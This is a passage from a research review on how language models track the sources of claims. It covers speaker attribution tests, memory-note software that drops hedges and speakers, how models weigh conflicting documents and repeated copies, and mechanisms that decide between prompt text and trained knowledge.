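*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a word-pair test from research on people. In some trials the model receives two words and copies out the second. In others it receives only the first word and makes up a second. It then has to say whether the second word came from the user or from itself. Because the model writes the second word in both cases, it has to check whether the user had already supplied it.

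The researchers tested six open models: Gemma 3 12B and 27B, a variant of each trained to run at lower numerical precision, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama 4. When asked about the source within the same trial, every model correctly identified all of its own words.

A model that always answered "mine" would also get this perfect score. Gemma 3 12B tended to do this. When the steps of a trial were spread over separate turns, it correctly attributed only 48% of the user's words. Llama 3.3 70B correctly attributed 94% of the user's words when everything happened in one turn and 100% over separate turns, so it could tell the user's words from its own.

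Many of the errors on the user's words began before the model was asked whose word it was, when it miscopied the word it had received. If the user gives "dream" and the model writes "sleep", the question of whose word it was has no good answer. This error, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination, is a failure to encode what the source said, and it was the strongest predictor of a wrong attribution. When the copy was correct, their statistical model estimated accuracy at 91% for Gemma 3 12B and above 95% for the other models whose results allowed a reliable estimate.

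Results from Gemma 3 12B show that copying a word and attributing it are separate abilities. Spreading the steps over several turns cut the share of words it miscopied from 63% to 10%. But its accuracy in attributing the words it copied correctly fell from 100% to 54%, barely better than guessing.

In a second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 word pairs before answering the source questions. The pattern reversed. Without feedback, the models correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own.

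Those two figures average 57%, and guessing would give 50%. So the reversal is mostly a change in which answer the models gave more often, and they had become poor at telling the sources apart. The statistic d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a respondent distinguishes two kinds of item, regardless of which answer they favour, and is zero if they can't distinguish them at all. Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ of about zero. In 376 of 400 runs, one variant of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user.

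Llama 3.3 70B was again the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 in the shorter version of the test and 1.6 in the longer one. A respondent with no bias toward either answer would get about 84% and 79% correct at those values.

Telling the models after each answer whether they were right didn't help on average, bringing accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B began attributing its own words to the user and the user's words to itself more often than not. Guessing could hardly produce such a consistent reversal, so the model probably had some information about the source of each word.

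Miscopied words can't account for all the errors after the delay. Without feedback, accuracy on the user's words was 79% when the model had copied them correctly and 68% when it hadn't. The original exchange was part of the same conversation, so this looks like a failure to retrieve the source. But the researchers kept their software's default limit on context length. If the longer conversations exceeded it, the earliest turns would have dropped out, leaving the model with nothing to retrieve.

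The experiment is good evidence that a model can pass an immediate source test and fail a delayed one, but it gives little idea of how often today's best models confuse their own claims with the user's. The six models come from only two families and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Word pairs also differ from real conversations, in which people usually make claims that fit their role and earlier remarks.

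### Conversations with several speakers

More speakers make the task harder, even when every line names its speaker. In *M3-SLU*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a test from recordings of dinner parties, business meetings, two-person conversations and scenes from the television series *Friends*. Most of the systems they tested worked from audio, which adds transcription errors, but they also gave two small models perfect transcripts that separated the speakers.

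With such a transcript, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 96% of questions about the content of a conversation. It correctly answered 58% of questions about whether the same person had said or done two different things, where guessing gives 50%. Mistral 7B scored 87% and 54% on the two types of question.

The information about speakers was in the text. To answer the second kind of question, a model has to find two remarks, look up the speaker of each and compare them. The difficulty may be related to the one Bogdan and Lindsey found with sentences that require links to two characters at a single token. Content questions are easier partly because a model can often answer them without knowing who spoke.

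Larger models probably do better. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 65% on the same-speaker questions using an imperfect automatic transcript, higher than either small model scored with a perfect one. The study didn't test a large model with a perfect transcript, so its results don't show whether frontier models still have this problem.

### What ends up in a memory note

In the cases so far, the text usually still contained evidence about the source. That evidence can be lost when a model works over many sessions. An agent (a model that carries out tasks over a series of steps) often relies on memory software, which has a model write short notes on each conversation. In later sessions, the agent may have only these notes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents keep track of evidence, recommends storing the source and history of every note, because otherwise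 a later check can examine only the wording of the claim and not its basis.

In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), independent researcher Alex Kwon found that two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, store tentative remarks as facts. He tried five wordings of a casual, hedged remark that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted to administrator. Both products stored all five as a confident statement that Alice was an administrator, while software that stored each message verbatim kept the tentative wording. Kwon then tried four different models for writing mem0's notes, and each removed the hedge from at least four of the five remarks.

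A third product, Zep, stores its notes as a network of linked facts and tries to reconcile new information with old. In 12 tests, it never recorded a "probably" claim as a fact. But it dropped the speaker from all 12 claims that named one and recorded 11 of 12 rumours as facts. Zep also keeps the original message, so a later step can still recover the source by checking it.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, ran a much larger test on newer models. They made 350 pairs of histories from 50 records of customer-service conversations. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it directly, and in the other it comes only from another source, such as a third-party report, a software tool or a suggestion by the assistant. For example, the claim that the user lives in Seattle could come from the user or from a report that the user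 never confirmed.

The researchers tested each of seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models recorded at least some claims from other sources in notes that gave the claims more authority than their sources justified. The remaining combination avoided the error only by storing none of those claims.

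The figure of 48 out of 49 shows how widespread the error is, not how often it occurs. On average, the models left out 74% of the claims that the user hadn't made, stored 8% with their status intact, and stored 18% with too much authority. So they lost the relevant information about the source for about two-thirds of the claims they kept. GPT-5.5 gave too much authority to about 5% of the claims, compared with about 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because GPT-5.5 stored fewer of them.

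The models took the speaker into account, storing 62% of the claims that came from the user and only 26% of the same claims when they came from elsewhere. They seem to have used the source to decide what to keep and then left it out of the note, so the model that reads the note later does not have it.

As with users' false beliefs, the models did much better when instructed. When Zhan and colleagues required them to keep the claim, the models gave too much authority to 56% of the claims from other sources. When they were also told to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether anyone had endorsed the claim, this fell to 10%, with almost no change in how many claims they kept.

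### Memory for group chats

Some memory software goes further and merges people's views. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, point out that when two statements conflict, existing systems tend to overwrite the older one. This is sensible when one person has moved house or changed their mind. In a group chat, however, the statements may come from two people who disagree, and overwriting then leaves only the view of whoever spoke last.

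Yang and colleagues generated long workplace conversations in which the right answer can depend on who is asking. The best memory system they tested answered 46% of the questions correctly. A simple keyword search over the messages got 43%, better than most of the purpose-built systems. The researchers kept only questions that a competent search-based system had failed to answer, so these scores are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating everyday accuracy.

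*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) uses generated chats among friends, relatives and acquaintances, in groups of 4 to 30. One question is who thought that the value of a photography session lies in intention, not the number of pictures. Across all question types, four memory products using GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.12 and 0.18 out of 1, compared with 0.37 when the same model read the entire conversation. The products' notes therefore lost a lot of information, but this small, older model also struggled when it had the full conversation.

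Owolabi then built a simple system that files each fact under the person it concerns instead of the person who mentioned it. Scores on attribution questions rose to 0.78, from between 0.25 and 0.46. The distinction matters because claims in a group chat often involve two people. If Alice says that Bob has agreed to a plan, the claim is about Bob and the evidence for it comes from Alice.

The system in *SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) records both. It also keeps every message verbatim with its speaker's name, and links each derived note to the messages that support it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one configuration answered 69.2% of Owolabi's questions correctly, almost the same as the 69.4% when the model read the full conversations. On the workplace questions, the best configuration reached only 48%. Keeping the speaker's name preserves who said what, but a system still has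 to find the right messages and work out which are current.

### When the note does name its source

Even if the software includes the source in the note, the next model may ignore it. Kwon tested this with an agent that decides whether to grant people access to a computer system. Alice's true clearance was "viewer", but the agent's memory contained the false claim that she was an administrator. He wrote seven versions of the claim, combining different sources with different degrees of confidence, and gave each version directly to five models.

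| Wording of the claim | Requests wrongly granted (range over five models) |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same, as something "a user states" | 47–81% |
| The same, from the "system of record" | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0–40% |
| Something "a user thinks" | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

Kwon concludes that the agents respond to how confidently a claim is phrased, not to its source. The hedges clearly had an effect, but the evidence that the agents ignored the source comes mainly from the second row. An access-control agent should probably trust a user's word less than an official record, yet only Claude Haiku 4.5 granted noticeably fewer requests when the claim came from a user.

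The "system of record" row is weaker evidence because the agents had no way of knowing the label was false, and a careful human clerk would have trusted it too. The label also could not have increased the agents' trust, because the bare claim had already brought them to 81%, the highest rate possible with this mix of requests.

Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like a flat assertion. Kwon looked at the reasons three models gave for granting access on this basis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the weakness of the evidence in 18 of 19 cases but still granted access, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B never mentioned it. Sonnet evidently detected the hedge but didn't act on it, whereas the other two may not have processed it as a hedge. This distinction is tentative because a model's written reasons don't always reflect how it reached a decision.

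There are only a few scenarios, and all are constructed. The crossed test used seven wordings, 12 sets of requests and one fictional employee. A second task, in which an agent approves expenses, gave the same result for the source labels. Kwon ran the models at a setting that removes random variation, so the percentages are exact for these scenarios but don't estimate how often models behave this way in real use.

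### Out-of-date notes and a second source

A claim can also become false after someone has stored it. Kwon wrote short conversations in which a speaker mentions early on that Alice is an administrator, before the topic changes. Alice's clearance later drops to viewer. In one version someone mentions this in the same conversation, and in the other the change happens outside it.

When the conversation contained the correction, both mem0 and LangMem updated the note, and the agent didn't wrongly grant any of the 16 requests. When it didn't, both kept a note stating without qualification that Alice had been promoted. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

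Nothing in the stored note indicated that it might be out of date. If the note had kept the original wording and occasion ("someone mentioned in March that Alice had been promoted"), the agent would have had a reason to check. The outdated claim itself wasn't a software error, because no memory system can record information it never received.

Warning agents didn't solve the problem. When Kwon told them that a remembered clearance was unreliable and to refer any decision that depended on it to a human, they referred every decision, even when the memory was correct. With only one record, they couldn't tell whether the memory was correct.

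Kwon added a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, while the memory still listed her as an administrator. All three models tested made the right decision every time, without referring anything to a human. They also granted legitimate requests when the two records agreed. The directory was authoritative and correct by design, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do if the second source were also out of date, or if neither source were clearly authoritative.

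## When documents in the prompt disagree, which one does the model follow?

Chatbots often search the web before they answer, so their context can contain pages that contradict each other. In Kwon's test, one of the two records was an official staff directory that was always right, but any web page may be wrong. The model has to rely on cues such as who published a page, how it is worded, or how many other pages agree with it.

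### What made a web page convincing in 2024

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built ConflictingQA, a dataset of contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on each side, extracted the most relevant passage from each page, and showed five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, one "yes" passage and one "no" passage at a time. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

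The researchers then edited the passages to see what would raise the win rate. As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Compared with this, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or made the passage less convincing. Making the passage look more relevant to the question helped a lot, even when the only change was to put "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself at the top, which adds no evidence.

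When the models were prompted to rate how convincing a single passage was from 1 to 5, their ratings also had little to do with the passage's win rate.

The passages came without web addresses or dates, so a model could use only the text. The study therefore doesn't show whether these models would have followed a health agency over a blog.

### The same claim under a different name

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) isolated the effect of the source's name. The study changed one detail at a time in descriptions of 373 invented people, buildings, companies and other entities, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Because the entities don't exist, a model can't know the right answer from training. Each description was a plain table, so writing style couldn't affect which one the model followed.

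The sources were invented too, and included local newspapers, government offices such as a civil registry, individuals such as "Matthew Chen", and social media accounts such as "@GrantedMortal7505". The model saw two tables and had to choose between their values, labelled A and B. The researchers ran every pair in both orders on 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all open-weight (anyone can download the weights).

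They define source preference as the change in an answer's probability once the prompt names the sources:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one table gives a woman's birth year as 1961 and the other gives 1964. Without sources, the model gives 1961 a probability of 0.55, perhaps only because that table comes first. The researchers then name a civil registry as the source for 1961 and a social media account as the source for 1964, and the probability of 1961 rises to 0.70. The source preference is the difference, 0.15 in favour of the registry. Subtracting the first probability removes the effect of whatever made the model lean towards 1961 before the sources were named.

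Every model preferred a claim with a named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 preferred both government offices and newspapers to either people or social media accounts. When all the models' preferences were combined, government ranked first, newspapers second, and the other two last. All the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

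These preferences sometimes differed from the models' responses when they were asked directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source comparison, the model named one source as more credible but favored the other in its answers.

The ranking is a reasonable default, but it has exceptions. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Their own experiment didn't test whether models make such exceptions, because none of its invented sources had expertise on a particular topic.

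A cautious person would answer most of these questions by saying only that the tables disagree, so the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, whether or not the prompt named sources. A few gave it much more, including Qwen2.5 32B, which gave it 59% without named sources and 46% with them. With this option available, 11 of the 13 models still produced the same ranking of sources, so the ranking doesn't come merely from forcing them to choose.

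The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and none of them is close to the frontier of late 2026.

### An extra copy counts for more than an extra source

Schuster and colleagues then paired a claim from a government office with a conflicting one from social media, and varied how the social media claim appeared. The table gives the average change in source preference, compared with showing the social media claim in a single table from a single account.

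| How the social media claim appeared | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, from the same account | 30.0 points |

All the models switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, but they stayed with the government's claim when the table appeared once with two names on it.

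A careful reader should give two independent accounts the same weight whether they share a table or have one each, and should ignore a second copy of the table from the same account. The models did almost the opposite. An extra account added about 4 to 6 points, while an extra copy of the table added about 28 to 30. Repeating a claim with no source was also usually enough to make the models choose it over a claim with a named source.

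The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

People also tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested for this by having models read a simulated news feed and then rate statements, some of which had appeared repeatedly in the feed. Gemma-3-4B rated the repeated statements as truer. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every measure, which suggests a general preference for familiar statements. GPT-5-nano did not rate them as truer and was mildly sceptical of them. The effect of repetition therefore depends on the model, and the results from Schuster and colleagues may not hold for newer models.

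Training can reduce the effect. Schuster and colleagues made two copies of Gemma-3-4B and froze one of them. They trained the other on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one of the tables appeared twice, and minimised

loss = 0.2 × D(plain prompt) + 0.8 × D(prompt with repetition).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Both terms compare the trained copy's answer with the frozen copy's answer to the plain prompt. The trained copy therefore learns to answer as if it had seen each table once.

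They trained the model on newspapers and individuals and tested it on government offices and social media. In the comparison between a government office and no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a drop of 79.2%. The model's preference for the government office also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points, which is 72.5% of its original size. These results also relied on a prompt that told the model to consider credibility.

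The method preserves the model's original preferences, sensible or not. In this experiment, deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well. Removing duplicates is harder on the web, where two similar pages might be copies or separate reports of the same event.

### The first document gets more weight

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, used more natural texts. Their dataset, ContextConflict, has 5,781 samples of six types:

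- Misinformation: a plausible false passage contradicts accurate evidence.
- Inferential: the evidence supports conflicting lines of reasoning, and only one is sound.
- Temporal: the claims hold at different times.
- Granularity: the answers are compatible but differ in detail, such as a general diagnosis and a specific infection.
- Perspective: the authors hold different opinions.
- Ambiguity: the documents describe different things that share a name.

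Misinformation, inferential and temporal conflicts have a right answer. GPT-5 found it in 62% of the misinformation conflicts, 44% of the inferential ones and 68% of the temporal ones. None of the seven models tested got more than 45% of the inferential conflicts right. For the other three types, the model had to write a summary that covered all the documents.

To measure how much each document contributed to a summary, the researchers removed documents in every combination and used a small separate model to calculate how much less likely the summary became. This way of dividing credit is called the Shapley value. In summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, the first document contributed 69% for ambiguity conflicts (an equal share would have been about 34%), 38% for granularity (about 19%) and 35% for perspective (about 22%). All seven models favoured the first document, and shuffling the documents didn't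 remove the bias.

A document's date is a different cue from its place in the prompt. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models conflicting summaries, figures and forecasts, and found that they followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about reliability.

Models do register that their documents conflict. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the final token, using matched prompts with and without a conflict. For most types of conflict, probes in the middle and later layers reached an AUC above 0.85, meaning that they would score a conflicting prompt higher than a consistent one more than 85% of the time. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and these probes could also have picked up other differences between the matched prompts.

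The researchers also ran the model on each document alone and averaged the resulting activations. They reasoned that if the model drew equally on all its documents, its activations when reading them together should be near this average. Instead, the model's activations leaned towards those for the first document throughout the network.

They then tried to correct this. Using a fifth of the data, they calculated the average direction from the model's activations when it read all the documents together to the average of its activations when it read each document alone. They shifted the activations a step in that direction each time the model generated a token. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts, from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation and from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential conflicts. The larger GPT-OSS-20B was already at 63% on temporal conflicts and gained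 about one point there, but 10 points on inferential conflicts.

Moving a model towards an average of its documents makes it better at picking the right one, because a model that mostly follows the first document will be wrong whenever the answer is further down. The correction also did better than a generic push to rely more on the context in five of six comparisons, so it is less likely that the model improved simply by relying more on the prompt.

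### Answers that hide the disagreement

A model can also follow one document without mentioning that another contradicts it. Common accuracy checks miss this because they accept a claim if any document supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that compares each claim with each document separately.

A language model splits the answer into single claims, then labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. The researchers calculate two scores from these labels, and lower is better for both.

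The count score is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. In the worked example, this is four claims out of six, or 0.67. The ratio score also reflects how one-sided the evidence is. It is the number of documents that contradict a claim divided by the number that either support or contradict it, averaged over the claims. A claim with three documents for it and one against gets 0.25. The average in the worked example is 0.38.

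A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so carefully qualified claims are easier to support. For example, a page about severe allergies contradicts an answer that says everyone should get vaccinated, but supports one that says most people should and a few have medical reasons not to.

Three models wrote short reports from 100 sets of conflicting passages from ConflictingQA. About half of the claims in the reports had documents both for and against them. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute information and mention conflicts lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's count score only from 0.513 to 0.502, and raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.539 to 0.558.

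These small changes may reflect the measure more than the models. The scoring can split a sentence like "A reports X; B reports Y" into two claims, each contradicted by a document, so a report that carefully names its sources can score as badly as one that leaves out the disagreement. The measure also treats all documents as equally reliable, so it lowers a model's score for rightly dismissing a conspiracy site.

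Even so, telling a model about the conflicts seems to help. Liu and colleagues gave their results to models that had answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and let them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only instructed to weigh the evidence. In one failure, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only importing and selling chewing gum, then switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking documents said that chewing it was also illegal.

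### Why sources matter in some tests and barely in others

Schuster and colleagues found that naming a source changes the model's answer. But Kwon found that agents reading a single stored claim responded to how confident it sounded and hardly at all to where it came from. Whether anything else in the prompt contradicts the claim may partly explain the difference.

The best evidence on this question comes from Ahdritz and Kleiman's media literacy benchmark, *The SMeL Test* (2025). They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of known sources, from Encyclopedia Britannica to the forum 4chan and the fan fiction site fanfiction.net, and gave each document a matching web address. The prompts told models to ignore untrustworthy sources and, in one task, to answer "I don't know" if they had nothing reliable.

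In that task, only an unreliable document contained the answer. In another task, a reliable document gave a slightly different answer. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction. In the first column, a model failed if it used the fan fiction's answer, and in the second, it failed if it didn't give the reliable document's answer.

| Model | Fan fiction only | Fan fiction against a reliable document |
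|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 30–38% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24–28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 7–16% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 2–7% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 3–8% |

o3 almost always accepted a fact from a story when it had no other source, and almost always rejected it when an encyclopedia or newspaper contradicted it. The models that reason before answering (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3) resolved contradictions best.

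A third task suggests that having a reliable document in the prompt isn't enough to keep a model from using claims from an unreliable one. Models had to write a factual summary from one reliable document and one piece of fan fiction, each containing a fact that the other neither mentioned nor contradicted. Facts from the fan fiction got into about half of o3's summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing, but its summary still included a grant programme found only in the story.

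This fits Kwon's results well. The agents stopped relying on the stored note once the directory contradicted it, even when Kwon hadn't warned them about the note.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, found something similar in Claude Opus 5, a much newer model. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain, and the only code in the prompt was wrong. When the user announced the records in advance, the model gave the wrong code in 60 of 60 trials if it appeared as ordinary text and in 57 of 60 if it appeared as the output of a software tool. In an earlier run, the model had a tool for checking the code. It used the tool in all 96 trials and never gave the wrong code, although the instructions in that run were also different.

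Another difference is that Schuster and colleagues measured changes in probability, while Kwon counted decisions. If a weaker source lowers an agent's confidence from 0.95 to 0.85, the agent will probably still grant access, and Kwon's test will show no effect. A better source couldn't raise the rate either, because it was already at its maximum.

A contradiction isn't always enough to make the source matter. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, for a number, then told them that a real news outlet had given a figure, usually a false one. The conflict was usually between the outlet's figure and the model's own first answer. How much the models changed their answers had almost nothing to do with how reliable the outlet was. Its popularity mattered about twice as much, though still not much, and newer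 and larger models did no better.

*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that a single endorsement shifted models' answers more when the endorser had more expertise. For example, a board-certified physician's endorsement had more effect than a medical student's. This was true whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong, and reasoning models were susceptible too.

The likely difference is how directly the label indicates the source's reliability. "Board-certified physician" states the person's expertise, and "civil registry" fairly clearly implies an official source. When the label is a news outlet's name, a model has to recall how reliable the outlet is and then apply that knowledge. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that misjudging a source's reliability and failing to use a correct judgement are separate problems. The models in the SMeL Test often had the second problem. All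 of them could identify the better sources, but they didn't consistently rely on those sources.

Even when sources conflict, their wording affects how much influence they have on a model's answer. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same number, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps. A source that disagreed with the other three had almost no influence when it gave no reasons, but the models' estimates moved much closer to its figure when it described a plausible method.

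Models shifted their answers almost as much for impossible statistics as for valid ones. One source, for example, claimed a margin of error of 0.03 points for a percentage based on a sample of 2,400, when the real margin would be nearly 2 points. Yet when they reviewed the source's message alone, all six models caught this error at least 95% of the time.

This differs from Wan and colleagues' 2024 finding that adding references to a passage didn't help. The models here are newer, and they were asked to estimate a number rather than answer yes or no, so it's hard to say which change explains the difference.

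The evidence so far suggests that a claim's wording matters with or without a competing claim, while its source's name matters mainly when claims conflict and the name makes the source's standing obvious. None of these experiments directly tested wording against source, for example by pairing a hedged claim from a government office with an unhedged one from a social media account.

### Weighing, counting and averaging

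The models' ranking of government over newspapers over individuals shows that they weigh sources, because only the names changed. Their response to repetition is mostly not source weighing. A model that treated each account as a witness would have responded to the number of accounts, but these models responded to the number of copies. The preference for the first document has nothing to do with sources. All of these effects can influence the same answer. In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, models with a stronger bias towards a position in the prompt tended to show weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4).

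Whether this counts as averaging depends on which of the three senses we mean. The source preference test can't show a compromise answer, because the model has to pick A or B. A probability of 0.70 for A means the model would choose A in about seven of ten samples, either because it merged the sources into one credence or because it could be following different sources on different runs.

Pradhan and Goley provide the clearest example of a compromise. Their Source Preference Index measures how far the model's estimate moves from the other sources towards the dissenter:

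index = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the others)

The index is 1 if the model sides with the dissenting source and 0 if it sides with the others. In one trial, three sources put the figure at about 82% and an analyst called Andre put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on "around 52-55%", a range that no source had given, for an index of 0.82 to 0.91. Giving all four sources equal weight would have produced about 74%, or an index of 0.25, so the model's average was weighted heavily toward Andre's figure.

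When the dissenter gave a sound method and valid statistics, the average index ranged from 0.24 for Qwen 32B to 0.72 for Sonnet 4.5. These averages don't show how common compromises are, since a model that sided fully with the dissenter in half the trials and with the others in the rest would average 0.5 without ever compromising.

Sonnet kept track of who had said what even as it blended the figures, so its compromise wasn't a pooled belief. While working out its estimate, it referred to Andre by name and called his margin of error suspicious. A model can always go back to documents that are in its prompt, so a blended answer is weak evidence that it has lost track of its sources.

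A merged degree of belief is harder to rule out. Testing for one would require something like Smolin and Wilder's bets, with two conflicting documents in the prompt. If the model bet as though it had a single degree of belief somewhere between the two documents' claims, it would have merged them in its actions, even if it could still report each one correctly.

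## Can a model tell whether its answer came from the prompt or from training?

A document in the prompt can also contradict what the model learned in training. A model given the sentence "The capital of France is Rome" may still answer "Paris", although the prompt doesn't mention Paris.

A model could use the right source without being able to say which one it used. It could also encode internally which source it used and still report the wrong one. So we need separate evidence that a model uses the right source, encodes which source it used, and reports that source truthfully.

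### Passages that contradict the model

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a question without supporting text and record its answer. They then give it a passage that supports a different answer and ask again.

An early version comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They trained T5, a Google model, to answer questions from passages, then swapped the answer in each passage for another name. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

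memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers).

The ratio depended on both model size and fine-tuning. On questions from the training data, it rose from below 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion), which suggested that larger models would increasingly ignore what they read. Models fine-tuned on passages less relevant to the question also ignored passages more often, while adding name-swapped passages to the training data cut the ratio on those questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

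Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, pointed out that swapping names produces odd texts. For example, a passage that names London instead of Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States may still mention the Washington Monument. They instead asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to answer questions and give some background for each answer, then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer. To check that the first answer was firm, they showed each model its own background text and dropped any question on which its answer changed. Answers changed on 2 to 17% of questions in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

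The models often kept their own answers when the passage had been changed only by swapping a name, but usually gave them up when the passage was coherent. When two coherent passages contradicted the model's answer, GPT-4 kept its answer 9% of the time and ChatGPT 4%. The models therefore kept their answers in the name-swap case partly because those passages were unconvincing.

Xie and colleagues also put one passage supporting the model's answer and one contradicting it in the same prompt, and found what they call confirmation bias. GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time, but ChatGPT did so only 43% of the time, so the bias was clear in some models and not in others.

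All of these models are now old, and more recent work shows that a single phrase can decide which source a model follows. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B false claims about the colours of familiar things. The model followed the claim 90% of the time when the prompt said, for example, that the grass was "definitely purple", and 14% of the time when the prompt called the same claim an unverified rumour. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference.

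### Heads that remember and heads that copy

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed a mechanism in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* for how the answer from the prompt competes with the answer from training. They studied two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using prompts that state a false capital and then ask for the capital.

In Jin and colleagues' account, early layers add information about France from training to the token "France". Attention then carries the question to the final token. In later layers, some attention heads, which they call memory heads, extract "Paris" from the token "France", while others, which they call context heads, copy "Rome" from the false sentence. When GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", blocking the final token's attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and blocking its attention to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely.

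They tested the account by removing heads. To score a head, they took its output from a run with the capital in the prompt blanked out, inserted it into the normal run, and measured how the balance between the two answers changed. They then zeroed the output of the heads that most hindered the kind of answer they wanted. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of answers based on parametric knowledge from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share based on the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

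This is good causal evidence that the heads matter for questions about capitals, but the effect was weaker elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, removing the context heads found using questions about capitals raised the share of parametric answers from 59% to 98% on those questions, but only from 37% to 51% on a dataset that asked for countries. Jin and colleagues also warned that removing the heads may damage other functions.

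In one of their experiments, they put both a true and a false sentence about the capital in the prompt. GPT-2 XL gave the answer that agreed with its parametric knowledge 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the word from the true sentence instead of extracting it from "France". Training seems to have determined which word the model copied from the prompt, which makes it harder to say where the answer came from.

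Later work casts doubt on whether each head has a fixed role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared one-sentence contradictions with coherent false passages in Gemma-2b. Two of the four heads they ranked as the strongest context heads on the one-sentence prompts had the opposite effect on the coherent passages. Removing more heads didn't always help. On the coherent passages, the probability of the true answer was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 after removing the one head whose removal helped most, 0.24 after removing the top three and 0.14 after removing the top ten. Li and colleagues conclude that the same head can contribute to answers from the prompt and to answers from training, depending on its input. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites this result as a reason to doubt that changing one head will steer a model reliably.

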